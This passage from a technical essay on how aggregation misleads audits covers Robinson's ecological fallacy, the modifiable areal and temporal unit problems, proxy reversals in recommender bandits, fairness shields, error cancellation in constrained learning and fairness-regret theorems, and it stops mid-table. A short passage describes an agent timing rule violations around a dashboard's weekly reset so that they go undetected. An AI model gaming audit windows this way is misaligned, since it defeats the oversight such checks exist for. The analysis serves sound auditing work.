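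In the assistant's record, let x be 1 for an answer with a search and y be 1 for a wrong answer. The covariance inside the weeks averages +0.066, and the covariance between them is −0.006, which makes +0.060 in all. The published totals preserve only the −0.006. That is a tiny number, but a correlation is the covariance divided by the spread of each quantity, and grouping shrinks the spreads too. Single answers are all 0 or 1, while the weekly search rates are 0.4 and 0.6 and the weekly error rates 0.32 and 0.20. The correlation is therefore +0.27 across answers and −1 across weeks. (With only two weeks it had to be +1 or −1, since two points always lie on a line.)

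Robinson gives the general relation. Let r be the correlation across individuals, r_w the average correlation inside the areas, and η² the share of a quantity's variation that lies between areas. The correlation across areas is then

r_e = [ r − r_w √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) ] / (η_X η_Y).

If 4% of the variation in each quantity lies between areas, this becomes r_e = 25r − 24r_w. With r = 0.20, the area correlation is 0.68 if r_w = 0.18 and −0.28 if r_w = 0.22. A change of 0.04 in the correlation within areas, which few people would notice, is enough to turn the area correlation from strongly positive to negative.

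Robinson thought the correlation within areas (r_w) was never larger than the overall correlation (r), and that area correlations (r_e) would therefore normally be too high. The foreign-birth figures contradict this, because r_e is negative and r is positive, which the equation allows only if r_w is larger than r.

Robinson also expected the correlation to grow as small areas merge into larger ones, as it did from states to divisions. The thesis chapter tested this by randomly merging 400 simulated regions into 40, and repeated the merging 1,000 times. An original correlation of 0.80 fell to 0.75 on average when neighbouring regions were very alike, and stayed at 0.80 when neighbours tended to differ. Some moderate correlations did tend to rise. Grouping can shrink the covariance faster or slower than the spreads of the two variables, so an analyst who doesn't know how the cases are arranged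 cannot tell whether grouping has raised or lowered the correlation.

### What totals alone permit

Group totals limit what the individual rates can be. In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis answered Robinson by working out the highest and lowest individual rates that a set of totals allows. Robinson's figures for New England show that this range can be wide for one group and narrow for another. Among residents aged ten and over, 76,000 were Black, 6,626,000 were white and 244,000 were illiterate. These totals allow any Black illiteracy rate from 0% to 100%. But even if every Black resident was illiterate, 168,000 of the illiterate people must have been white, so the white rate lay between 2.5% and 3.7%. The true rates were about 5% for Black residents and 3.6% for white ones.

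Shorter windows can narrow these bounds. Suppose a hiring program receives 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B over two months, and selects 100 people. From these totals alone, anywhere from 0 to 100 of the people selected could be from group B. Suppose the auditor also has the monthly totals.

| | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Selected | Places B can have got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
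| Month 1 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 to 20 |
| Month 2 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Both months | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 to 30 |

The first month had 90 places and only 80 applicants from A, so at least 10 places went to B. Over both months, B got 10 to 30 places and A got 70 to 90, so the impact ratio is at most 0.43. The auditor has established a large gap in outcomes without seeing any applications, but does not yet know whether the program treated the groups differently within either month.

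Also in 1953, the statistician Leo Goodman proposed a way to get a single estimate instead of a range. Goodman's regression assumes that each group has the same rate in every area or period. If A's rate is a, B's is b, and B makes up a share s of the applicants, the overall selection rate is a(1 − s) + bs, which is a straight line in s. The analyst fits the line and reads off a at s = 0 and b at s = 1.

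For an adaptive agent that assumption usually fails. In the hiring example the overall rate falls from 90% to 10% as B's share rises from 20% to 80%, and the line gives impossible selection rates of 117% for A and −17% for B. Suppose instead that the program had ignored group and selected 60% of all applicants in the first month and 40% in the second. The line would then give 67% for A and 33% for B, which are plausible rates that would suggest serious discrimination even though there was none within either month.

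In 1997 the political scientist Gary King combined the two approaches. His method lets each area have its own pair of rates and assumes that the pairs are draws from one bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. It keeps every pair within its bounds, so it cannot produce a rate of 117%. In its basic form, it still assumes that the rates are unrelated to the area's make-up. A program that grows stricter just as group B starts to apply breaks this assumption too, and the problem may not be detectable from totals alone.

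### Where the boundaries fall

Robinson used existing units, states and census divisions, but the country could have been divided differently. Geographers call the dependence of results on how an area is divided the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, distinguishes a scale effect, which appears when small units merge into fewer large ones, from a zoning effect, which appears when the borders move but the number of units stays about the same.

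Even a simple average can change with the units used. In 2000, 69% of the people in Washington, D.C. were non-white. Averaging the percentages for the city's 188 census tracts gives 72%, but averaging those for its 27 zip code areas gives 56%. These averages give each area the same weight, however few people live there, just as a per-user average gives a light user of a coding assistant the same weight as a heavy one.

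Correlations can move much further. In the best-known demonstration, in 1979, Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor took two variables with a correlation of 0.35 across the 99 counties of Iowa and merged the counties into larger zones in thousands of different ways. According to Penn State's *The Pitfalls of Spatial Data, II*, the correlations ranged from −1 to +1. The thesis chapter reports a similar exercise with artificial data on the same map. Over 1,000 random mergers into 45 zones, the correlation stayed between 0.15 and 0.49. With ten zones, it ranged from −0.76 to 0.90.

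Those extremes came from a search through random maps, and an honest analyst would not normally look for them. But units in ordinary use can also give different results. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, correlated population density with the 2020 Democratic vote, state by state. With congressional districts as the units, the correlation was almost perfectly negative in Idaho and almost perfectly positive in Minnesota and Louisiana. Idaho's figure means little because the state has only two districts. They also re-ran a published analysis of the Brexit vote using larger regions, which other studies of the referendum had used. In some of their models, the link between import competition and support for leaving was no longer statistically significant.

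Geographers disagree about what to do. Wong reports that some deny there is a problem, because different processes operate at different scales and should give different results. Others recommend repeating the analysis with several sets of units and publishing the full range of results. Lee, Rogers and Soifer found results so unstable that they put little trust in a check against one alternative map. They would rather have researchers use theory to justify their choice of unit. An auditor can base that choice on the standard the agent has to meet. If the standard protects each customer, the unit is the customer, and an analysis by sales region doesn't test whether the agent met the standard.

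### Bins, starting points and spans

Time has no natural borders either. Cheng and Adepeju (2014), in *Modifiable Temporal Unit Problem (MTUP) and Its Effect on Space-Time Cluster Detection*, identify three choices that an analyst makes when cutting up a record:

- the length of each bin, such as a day, a week or a month
- the starting point of the bins, such as whether a week begins on Sunday or Monday
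- the total span of the record, from its first day to its last

The starting point of a time window is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose a rule allows an agent at most five violations in any seven days, and the agent commits four over a weekend and four more on the Monday and Tuesday. A dashboard shows four violations in each week if weeks run from Monday to Sunday, but eight in one week if they start on Thursday. The agent has broken the rule, but the Monday weeks don't show it, and an agent that had learned when the counter resets could keep doing this indefinitely.

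Cheng and Adepeju varied all three choices using police records from the London borough of Camden from March 2011 to March 2012. They searched for hotspots with a program that slides cylinders over the map. Each cylinder's base is a circle with a radius of up to a kilometre, and its height is a stretch of time. The program compares the number of crimes inside each cylinder with the number expected if place and time were unrelated, and tests the difference against 999 random reshufflings of the data.

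The 2,160 burglaries gave the least stable results. The program found one significant hotspot with daily bins, one with weekly bins and one with monthly bins, each in a different place. With weekly bins, it found one hotspot if weeks began on Tuesday or Saturday, a different one if they began on Monday, Wednesday, Thursday or Friday, and none if they began on Sunday. It found one hotspot over the full 13 months and a different one after the researchers dropped the first and last months. When they dropped only one of those months, it found nothing significant.

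Some of these changes are smaller than they sound. The Sunday result had a p-value of 0.056, just over the 0.05 threshold, and the two null results for shortened spans had p-values of 0.055 and 0.071. The two strongest shoplifting hotspots and the two strongest violence hotspots appeared under every setting. Cheng and Adepeju suggest that a threshold of 0.005 would pick out such robust clusters, though they derived it from the same data it is meant to screen. They also interpret the differences between starting days as evidence that burglary varies over the week. This is doubtful, because a seven-day bin contains every day of the week whichever day it starts on.

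All three choices also determine which of an adaptive agent's policies fall into the same bin. A span that ends the day before an update excludes the new policy.

### From single cases to a policy

After Robinson, many researchers came to distrust group figures and trust individual ones. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a widespread belief in epidemiology that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the truth. The reverse error, inferring how a group or system behaves from individual cases, is called the individualistic fallacy. Idrovo cites authors who consider it just as important to recognise.

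Engineers can make this error when they choose what to reward. Suppose a company sends each of two messages to 1,000 people.

| | Clicked | Did not click | All recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 45 of 300 bought | 5 of 700 bought | 50 of 1,000 bought |
| Message B | 60 of 100 bought | 20 of 900 bought | 80 of 1,000 bought |

A bandit algorithm rewarded for clicks will settle on message A, which gets three times the clicks but fewer sales. A click still looks like a good early sign of a sale, because people who click are far more likely to buy, whichever message they got.

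*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, August 2026), by engineers at the online marketplace Thumbtack, examines this failure in systems that choose which message to send to which user. The true goal is a sale or booking that may come weeks later, so the system learns from a quicker substitute, or proxy. The engineers simulated five messages and built a proxy that equalled the true outcome plus noise and a bonus for each message, with the largest bonus for the worst message. The proxy's rank correlation with the true outcome was +0.77 across individual cases but −1.0 across the five messages, meaning that it ranked the messages in exactly the reverse order. A policy that maximised the proxy did 50% worse than choosing messages at random and 67% worse than always sending the best one.

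In a control simulation, the bonuses favoured the better messages. The correlation across cases was almost the same, at +0.80, so someone who looked only at the cases could hardly have told the two proxies apart. But the correlation across messages was +1.0, and the policy found the best message.

The engineers designed the first simulation to contain the reversal, so it proves that the reversal can happen but not how often it does. They also produced the reversal from public data on forest types. They trained a classifier with extra weight on rare classes, a routine step, and used its confidence as the proxy. As they increased the weight, the resulting policy went from 50% better than the best fixed choice to 83% worse. At a middle setting it was already 27% worse, while the correlation was still positive both across cases (+0.32) and across classes (+0.21), so the group-level check gives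 an earlier warning than the case-level one but not always early enough.

The only example from a live system is weaker evidence. In a test of about five push notifications, a same-day signal correlated positively with later sales across users, but its correlation across messages was about −0.8. When the engineers measured the signal over a longer window, the correlation across messages became positive. They rightly describe the test as underpowered. With five messages, 8 of the 120 possible rankings give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result about 7% of the time.

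A log may hold millions of users, but an analyst who asks whether a proxy ranks five actions correctly has only five data points, one for each action. Logging more users makes each action's average more precise but doesn't add data points. A strong correlation across users shows that the proxy helps predict who will buy. To learn whether a policy that optimizes the proxy will increase sales, the analyst has to compare average sales under different actions or whole policies, preferably after assigning them at random.

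Some kinds of conduct exist only across cases. Suppose three employers each use a screening program that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the three programs err independently, all three employers will reject the same good applicant in 1 of 1,000 cases. If the employers bought the same program and it makes the same mistakes each time, that rises to 100 in 1,000. Each employer's record of individual decisions could look identical in both situations. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to link the three employers' records and count rejections per applicant.

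## Theorems on fairness per round, per period and in the long run

If a rule limits the difference between two groups' selection rates to ten percentage points, someone still has to decide when to measure it. Computer scientists have worked out what passing under one choice guarantees about the others. An agent can pass a separate check in every period and fail over the whole record. It can also pass every check on the record so far while selecting almost no one from one group for a whole period. A program that learns as well as possible over the whole record may have to make far more mistakes about one group than about the other.

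### When to check

Alamdari and colleagues define long-term, periodic, anytime and bounded fairness using a status function and an aggregation function. The status function U takes the history up to step t, written hₜ, and returns a number for each person or group, such as the number of doses each country has received. The aggregation function turns those numbers into a fairness score. The total number of steps is T.

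Long-term fairness is the score of U(h_T). Periodic fairness with period p combines U(h_p), U(h_2p), U(h_3p) and so on, and anytime fairness is the case where p is one step. Bounded fairness combines the statuses at the steps that meet a stated condition.

In the vaccine example, the cheaper schedule puts country A ahead by 20,000 doses after the first month, 40,000 after the second and 20,000 after the third, but the countries are level at the end. Monthly checks reveal these gaps, but the size of the fault depends on whether the assessor uses the average gap, which is 20,000 doses, or the largest, which is 40,000. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, had a similar standard in practice. It wanted participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past allocations as an input.

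Every check in these definitions covers the record from the first step onwards, so U(h_2p) counts both periods. An auditor who resets the count at the start of each period applies a different standard, although both standards could be called periodic. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by computing each fairness measure on the history between two stated steps.

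A single run is also a unit of aggregation. Suppose a hiring program tosses a coin on its first day and from then on hires only from the winning group. Both groups have the same expected number of jobs, but every run is as unfair as possible. Alamdari and colleagues detect this by scoring each run before averaging. An average score can still hide a few very bad runs, so other researchers have looked for guarantees that hold in every run.

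### Fair windows with an unfair total

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, show that passing a separate check in every window does not guarantee a fair total. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, sets out the same example in more detail. With windows of 100 applicants it looks like this:

| | Group a | Group b | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 0 of 1 accepted (0%) | 0 of 99 accepted (0%) | 0 |
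| Window 2 | 99 of 99 accepted (100%) | 1 of 1 accepted (100%) | 0 |
| Both windows | 99 of 100 accepted (99%) | 1 of 100 accepted (1%) | 0.98 |

With windows of T applicants, the pooled gap is 1 − 2/T, so it grows as the windows get longer. For any tolerance below 100 percentage points, some pair of perfectly fair windows has a pooled gap that exceeds that tolerance.

A program can produce the same effect without rejecting everyone and then accepting everyone, which anyone would notice. Suppose it accepts 1 of 10 applicants from group a and 1 of 90 from group b in the first window, then 89 of 90 from a and 9 of 10 from b in the second. The gap in acceptance rates is 0.089 in each window, within a tolerance of 0.1. Over both windows, however, the program accepts 90% of group a and 10% of group b.

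If every window's gap is at most κ, the within-window part of the pooled gap is also at most κ, because it is a weighted average of the windows' gaps. Any amount by which the pooled gap exceeds κ must come from the mix effect. A designer who wants fairness in each window to carry over to the pooled data therefore has to keep each group's share of arrivals steady across windows, limit how much the selection rates change, or take earlier windows into account.

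### Three repairs

Cano and colleagues tried all three approaches in what they call a fairness shield, a small program that sits between a decision-maker and the people it judges. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the recommended decision and the cost of overruling it. It assigns infinite cost to any final record with a gap above κ, works backwards from the end of the window to compute the expected cost of accepting or rejecting at every earlier point, and chooses the option with the lower expected cost. The calculation needs only the number of applicants and acceptances in each group, so the researchers could build a shield for 100 decisions in about a second. In their tests, classifiers exceeded the tolerated gap in selection rates in 44% of cases without a shield and in none with one.

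A shield like this guarantees fairness over one window. The simplest way to cover many windows is to restart the shield at the start of each one. The total is then fair if each window contains equal numbers from the two groups. Cano Córdoba proves that it is also fair if each group's number stays constant from window to window. Both conditions keep the ratio between the groups fixed, so any given window contains the same fraction of each group's members. The mix effect then disappears, and the pooled gap is an average of the windows' gaps, which are all within κ.

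The researchers call the equal-numbers condition tight, because even a difference of one applicant can break the guarantee. But their example shows that the effect can be small. In the first window, 51 people from group a and 50 from group b apply, and 26 and 25 are accepted. In the second, 50 and 51 apply, and 25 from each group are accepted. The gap in acceptance rates is 1/102 in each window and 1/101 over both windows combined. A designer who allows a small margin below κ need not worry about imbalances of this size.

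A shield can keep each group's selection rate between fixed bounds l and u in every window, with u − l no larger than κ, instead of limiting the gap directly. A pooled rate lies between the lowest and highest of the rates it combines, so both groups' overall rates stay within the same bounds, however unevenly people arrive. The bounds are achievable only if each window has at least 1/(u − l) members of each group, which means ten for a tolerance of 0.1. With one or two applicants from a group, the possible rates are 0, 50% and 100%, which may all fall outside the bounds. The bounds also limit how far an agent can adapt. A program that selects half of all applicants in one month and a tenth in the next would break them even if it treated both groups alike.

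The third repair recomputes the shield at the start of each period from the whole record so far. It fails if one group is still rare. Suppose a program has accepted one of two applicants from group a and 49 of 98 from group b, and the next 99 applicants all come from b. If the last applicant in the period comes from a, that group's acceptance rate must become either a third or two thirds. No rate for group b is within 0.1 of both, so the shield cannot set b's rate to suit both outcomes. To rule out such cases, the theorem requires 1/nₐ + 1/n_b to be no larger than κ plus the gap so far, where nₐ and n_b are the numbers of applicants from each group at the end of the next period.

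Cano and colleagues tested the repairs on four standard datasets (income, criminal records, credit and bank marketing), with ten periods of 50 decisions. They measured the gap in selection rates and, separately, the gap in equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who deserved to be accepted.

| Shield | Selection rates: condition held | Selection rates: fair | Equal opportunity: condition held | Equal opportunity: fair |
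|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted each period | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Bounds on each group's rate | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Recomputed from history | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

The restarted shield did well although its condition never held. The shield with bounds did worst because it switches off when a group is too small. Restarting probably did well in large part because the test drew applicants from a fixed population, so the mix of groups varied only by chance from one period to the next. A program whose applicants change as it changes its policy is much closer to the two-window example above.

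These theorems cover metrics that subtract one group's rate from another's, so they don't cover the impact ratio. But a similar argument shows that if the groups' relative sizes are the same in every window and the impact ratio is at least 0.8 in each, the pooled impact ratio is also at least 0.8.

Recomputing from history guarantees a fair record from the first decision onwards, but it leaves more and more room for unfairness within later periods, which the success rates do not show. Suppose equal numbers from each group apply in each period, the tolerance κ is 0.1, and group a is ahead by exactly 0.1 after four periods. In the fifth, the program could accept 5% of group a and 95% of group b. The gap over all five periods would be (4 × 0.1 − 0.9)/5 = −0.1, which is within the tolerance. In general, the gap within the m-th period can be as large as (2m − 1)κ. Nothing in the shield's design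 favours such swings, since it overrules as little as possible, but the standard it enforces allows them.

### Steering towards a long-run target

Shields that intervene only when a breach is imminent tend to leave the record at the edge of the tolerated range. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a shield that pushes gently all the time and harder as the record becomes less fair. They require both running fairness, meaning that the record stays within the tolerated range after a burn-in period, and limit fairness, meaning that it eventually reaches a narrower range.

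Their main example is a website where two companies bid equally for advertising space and should each get half of it. Suppose the site's program picks company A only 30% of the time. The shield has a pivot, and an energy function ζ that is zero at the pivot and rises on either side. While A's share of the space is below the pivot, the shield leaves A's wins alone and flips B's wins with probability ζ(share). The share then settles at the value μ* for which

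μ* = p + (1 − p) ζ(μ*),

where p is the program's own rate. To reach 50% from 30%, ζ has to equal 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, at a share of one half. In the long run the shield flips 20% of all decisions, exactly the distance between the program's rate and the target. The share always settles between the program's rate and the pivot, so the designer has to put the pivot beyond the target and not on it.

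The short-run guarantee is much weaker. If the tolerated range extends 0.1 either side of μ*, the probability of being outside it after t decisions is at most 2 exp(−t/3200), which falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. This bound also applies to only one moment at a time. As Cano and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a guarantee with a fixed chance of error at each moment is almost certain to fail at some moment in an endless run. Summing the bound over all later decisions limits the probability of ever being outside the range from then on, and this sum falls below 5% after about 37,600 decisions. The true probabilities are lower, and the designers of the energy shield compute them exactly for the early part of the record.

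A version for two groups steers the gap between their acceptance rates in the same way. In tests with 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and classifier, and 500 people in each, the average gap at the end was 0.026 with the energy shield, 0.036 with the restarted shield and 0.072 with the shield recomputed from history. The energy shield overruled about 25 decisions on average, the restarted one 24 and the recomputed one 6. The comparison somewhat favours the energy shield, because it alone had a long-run target of 0.075, while the others only had to stay within 0.15. For someone who cares only about the looser limit, the recomputed shield meets it with about a quarter as many overruled decisions.

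The long-run theorem assumes that the underlying program does not change. If its maker keeps retraining it, only a shield that takes over the decisions can make the record converge to a chosen point. A steep enough energy function still keeps the long-run average within a range.

### Breaches offset by slack

An average can also meet a safety limit when half of the behavior it covers does not. This problem, called error cancellation, arises in constrained reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping a separate safety score above a threshold. The program works in episodes, such as single drone flights, and may change its policy after each one. Researchers judge it by its regret, which is normally its total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. For the safety constraint, they add up the shortfalls from the threshold.

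Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, contrast two ways to add them up. If c is the required score and Vₖ the expected score of the policy in episode k, then

weak regret = Σ (c − Vₖ), strong regret = Σ max(0, c − Vₖ).

Suppose the required score is 10 and the program alternates between policies that score 8 and 12. Over 1,000 episodes the weak regret is 0, because the next episode's surplus cancels each shortfall. The strong regret is 1,000. Rewards can cancel in the same way, since an unsafe policy may earn more than the best safe one and an overcautious policy may earn less. A program can therefore have no weak regret while being unsafe in every second episode. Müller and colleagues observe that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for crashing the vehicle into a wall.

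Such alternation is a natural product of a popular family of learning methods, called primal-dual. These methods put a price λ on falling short of the constraint and adjust it after every episode:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ − η(Vₖ − c), kept between zero and a maximum,

where η is the size of the adjustment. An unsafe policy drives the price up until the program becomes overcautious. The price then falls, and the program becomes unsafe again. The policies circle around the best safe one without settling on it, although their average converges to it. That is good enough for someone who trains a program in a simulator and then deploys a random choice from all its past policies. It is not good enough if the program has been flying real drones throughout.

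Efroni and colleagues identified the problem in 2020. According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Efroni's group achieved low regret without cancellation using algorithms based on linear programming, but not with those based on prices, and left open whether any price-based algorithm could. Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual method, in problems with a finite number of situations and episodes of fixed length. Their method rewards randomness in the policy and shrinks the price a little after every episode, which damps the swings until the policies themselves converge. They proved that its strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the share of episodes with a shortfall above any given size tends to zero. In small simulations, their algorithm's results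 matched the theorem, while the undamped algorithms kept accumulating breaches.

Strong regret still involves some averaging. Vₖ is the expected total over an episode, so slack at one step can offset a breach at another within the same episode, and a lucky run can offset an unlucky one under the same policy. Whether offsetting is acceptable depends on the harm. Under an annual spending cap, a frugal month can offset an extravagant one because only the total matters, but driving slowly at one time does not make up for breaking a speed limit at another.

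### Low regret and unequal errors

Regret is also measured over the whole record, and *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) proves that keeping it low can force a learner to treat two groups unequally overall. For each case, the learner decides how much to rely on each of a set of predictors, then finds out whether the case was truly positive or negative. Each predictor is fair on its own, in that it errs at the same rate on both groups. If cases arrived at random from an unchanging population, the learner could find the best predictor, stick with it and be just as fair.

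The proof of their Theorem 1 needs only two predictors. One predicts negative for every case. The other is wrong just over a quarter of the time in either group, whether the true label is positive or negative. The cases are in random order, half from group A and half from group B, and the record has two phases of equal length. Half of group A's cases are positive in each phase. Group B's cases are all negative in the first phase and all positive in the second, so half of each group's cases are positive over the whole record.

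In the first phase the cautious predictor errs only on A's positive cases, a quarter of the total, and so slightly outperforms the even-handed one. The learner has to rely mostly on the cautious predictor in this phase, because all later cases may be negative. The cautious predictor would then make no more errors, and a learner that had relied much on the even-handed one would have regret that grows in proportion to the length of the record. In the second phase the cautious predictor is wrong three quarters of the time, on all of B's cases and half of A's. The learner now has to switch almost at once, or it will do much worse than if it had used the even-handed predictor throughout.

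In a record of 1,600 cases, the learner would miss about this many of the positive ones:

| | Group A: positives missed | Group B: positives missed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 200 of 200 (100%) | no positive cases |
| Phase 2 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Both phases | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

A learner's false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it treats as negative. In the limit, this rate is 5/8 for group A and 1/4 for group B. By the theorem, every learner that has vanishing regret and ignores group membership can be driven to a gap between the two groups' rates that is arbitrarily close to 3/8.

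The published example depends on a near tie between the predictors in the first phase. A learner could have no gap by using the even-handed predictor throughout, which would add about one error per 100 decisions in that phase. But with a wider margin, where the even-handed predictor is wrong 30% of the time, the same reasoning still implies a gap of about 31 percentage points, and avoiding it would add five errors per 100 decisions in the first phase.

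Theorem 2 shows that a learner sometimes cannot prevent the gap even by taking group membership into account. One predictor now always predicts negative and the other always predicts positive, and an adversary chooses the outcomes after seeing how likely the learner is to make each prediction. The adversary makes cases from the smaller group positive only when the learner is about 99% likely to predict negative for them. If the smaller group makes up 30% of cases, the gap in false negative rates can approach 28 percentage points.

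This version is less worrying in practice because applicants do not usually turn out to be qualified just when a program is surest that they are not. The rate for the smaller group is also based on very few people, since at most about 1% of its cases are positive, and possibly as few as one in 10,000. The theorem does not extend to groups of equal size with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and Blum and colleagues leave open how balanced the groups must be before a fair learner becomes possible.

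### Discrimination or pooling

In the two-phase example, the learner treats both groups the same at every moment. The predictors favour neither group, and the learner chooses between them without using group membership. The false negative rates are equal in the second phase, and group B's rate is undefined in the first. *Fairness Shields* treats a gap as zero when one group has no relevant cases, so an auditor who followed that convention and checked each phase separately would pass the learner both times. The whole 37.5-point gap comes from when the positive cases arrived. On this view, the gap is a mix effect and not a fault in the learner.

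But the learner itself pooled the two groups when it judged its predictors. It was cautious in the first phase because group B's cases were all negative. Had it seen only group A, the cautious predictor would have been wrong half the time and the even-handed one a quarter of the time, so the learner would soon have settled on the even-handed one. It would then have missed about 100 of A's 400 positive cases instead of 250. The other 150 people lost out because of the pooling. Dividing the record by phase conceals this, because the policy in each phase is a mediator.

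The gap therefore does not come only from the auditor's arithmetic, although it does not show that the learner treated similar people differently at the same time. The learner meets a standard that requires one rule for everyone it sees on a given day, but it falls far short of Blum and colleagues' requirement that qualified members of both groups have the same chance over the whole deployment. An auditor can run a separate copy of the learner on each group's cases to find out how much of the gap the learner caused.

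### Equal error rates

Blum and colleagues also found that a learner can meet the standard of equal error rates, which requires the same share of wrong decisions in each group, counting false negatives and false positives together. Theorem 3 shows that a learner can do this with low regret by running a separate copy of the classic multiplicative weights algorithm for each group. The algorithm gives every predictor a weight of 1, multiplies that weight by a number slightly below 1 whenever the predictor errs, and relies on each predictor in proportion to its weight. Over many rounds, it does about as well as the best single predictor, and no better. Each predictor has the same error rate in both groups, so the two copies do too.

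In the two-phase example, the algorithm settles on the even-handed predictor for group A and makes about 200 errors in 800 cases. For group B, the cautious predictor makes no errors in the first phase and builds up a lead of 100. In the second phase that predictor is always wrong, but the algorithm takes about 133 cases to switch away from it and makes 200 errors in all. The error rates are equal because the copy of the algorithm used for group B reacts slowly. An algorithm that switched at once would make only 100 errors.

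| Learner | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner for both groups | 37.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Separate copies, multiplicative weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Separate copies, quick to switch | 25% | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |

The learner that satisfies equal error rates misses positive cases in group B at twice the rate it does in group A. The learner that adapts faster does better for group B and no worse for group A, and its false negative rates are equal, but it violates equal error rates. Theorem 5 shows more generally that algorithms capable of tracking a changing best predictor can violate equal error rates even when each group has its own copy of the algorithm.

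Theorem 4 shows why separate copies matter. It uses two predictors and four phases of equal length. In the first phase, group A arrives and the first predictor is always right. The second predictor is always right in the next two phases, when B arrives and then A. In the last phase, B arrives and the first predictor is always right again. Each predictor is therefore right half the time in each group. A single learner picks the right predictor soon after each of A's phases begins. When B arrives, the other predictor becomes the right one, but its overall record takes the whole phase to catch up. The learner gets nearly every case from A right and nearly every case from B wrong.

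Blum and colleagues recommend equal error rates only where all mistakes are about equally harmful, as in speech recognition or online advertising. If half the applicants from each of two ethnic groups are qualified, a college that admits everyone from one group and nobody from the other has a 50% error rate for both groups.

### Fairness in hindsight

All the standards so far compare groups. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) applies individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions, to decisions made at different times. Suppose a bank grants one applicant a small loan and later grants a similar applicant a much larger one. Under fairness-across-time, this is unfair to the first applicant, because similar people must get similar loans whenever they apply. The loans satisfy fairness-in-hindsight, which requires only that each decision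 be at least as favourable as earlier ones for similar people, with some allowance for how much the people differ.

The two-sided standard makes learning almost impossible. A bank that enters a new market may not know whether young borrowers default more or less often than older ones. Whatever amount it lends its first 18-year-old customer, it must lend the same to every later 18-year-old, even after learning that the amount was too high or too low. Gupta and Kamble prove that, except in trivial cases, the bank's expected regret then grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

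Under the backward-looking standard, the bank can still learn if it begins cautiously. The researchers' algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, gives everyone a small loan until it is confident enough about who repays. It then lends more to good risks and never lends anyone less than the original amount. A very small first loan slows learning because few people default on it, but a large one commits the bank to lending that much to bad risks forever. With the right first amount, regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions in a wide range of settings, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case.

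Gupta and Kamble compare the standard to legal precedent and to customers who judge a price by what others paid before. Its main limitation is that it lets decisions grow more lenient over time but not stricter. A recruiter who grows stricter as vacancies fill violates it the first time they reject someone as good as an earlier recruit, even if no jobs are left. Heidari and Krause, whose work Gupta and Kamble describe, instead use a time window and require similar treatment only for people who arrive within a fixed number of periods of one another. The recruiter could meet that standard by waiting long enough between changes.

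Fairness in hindsight also puts the whole burden of learning on the people who come first, who may belong disproportionately to one group. Suppose the bank lends $1,000 to each of its first 100 customers and $5,000 to each of the next 100, all equally creditworthy. If group A supplies 80 of the early customers and 20 of the later ones, and group B supplies the rest, A's members receive $1,800 on average and B's $4,200. No customer receives a smaller loan than a similar customer before them, so the bank meets the individual standard, yet group A receives 43% as much per person as group B. Cimpean and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement when they trained programs for hiring and fraud detection, where fairness between groups and fairness between individuals did not necessarily imply each other.

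## Models in which decisions change the people being measured

The theorems on shields mostly assume that the program's decisions do not affect the stream of applicants. That is unrealistic in lending, where a customer who repays a loan gets a better credit score, one who defaults gets a worse score, and one the bank turns away may never apply again.

When an agent's decisions change people's scores, effort or willingness to take part, they create a feedback loop. The next window's metric covers the changed population, so the same policy can give different results in two windows. If the agent retrains, it also learns its next policy from the changed population. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar loop in which users from a group that gets less exposure become less active, while the favoured group engages more and gets still more exposure.

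### One round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a single round of this loop. For a group in which a share π(x) of people have credit score x, the average score changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where τ(x) is the share of people with score x who get a loan and Δ(x) is the average change in their scores afterwards. People without a loan keep their old score. Liu and colleagues call a positive Δμ improvement, zero stagnation, and a negative Δμ decline or "active harm".

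Suppose a bank earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, so it profits only from borrowers who are more than 80% likely to repay. Repaying raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan raises a borrower's score on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. Of every 100 people in group A, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. In group B, 70 have a 90% chance and 30 have a 40% chance.

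If a regulator requires equal approval rates, the bank will choose the most profitable common rate, which depends on the relative size of the groups.

| Policy | Approved, A | Approved, B | Average score change, A | Average score change, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
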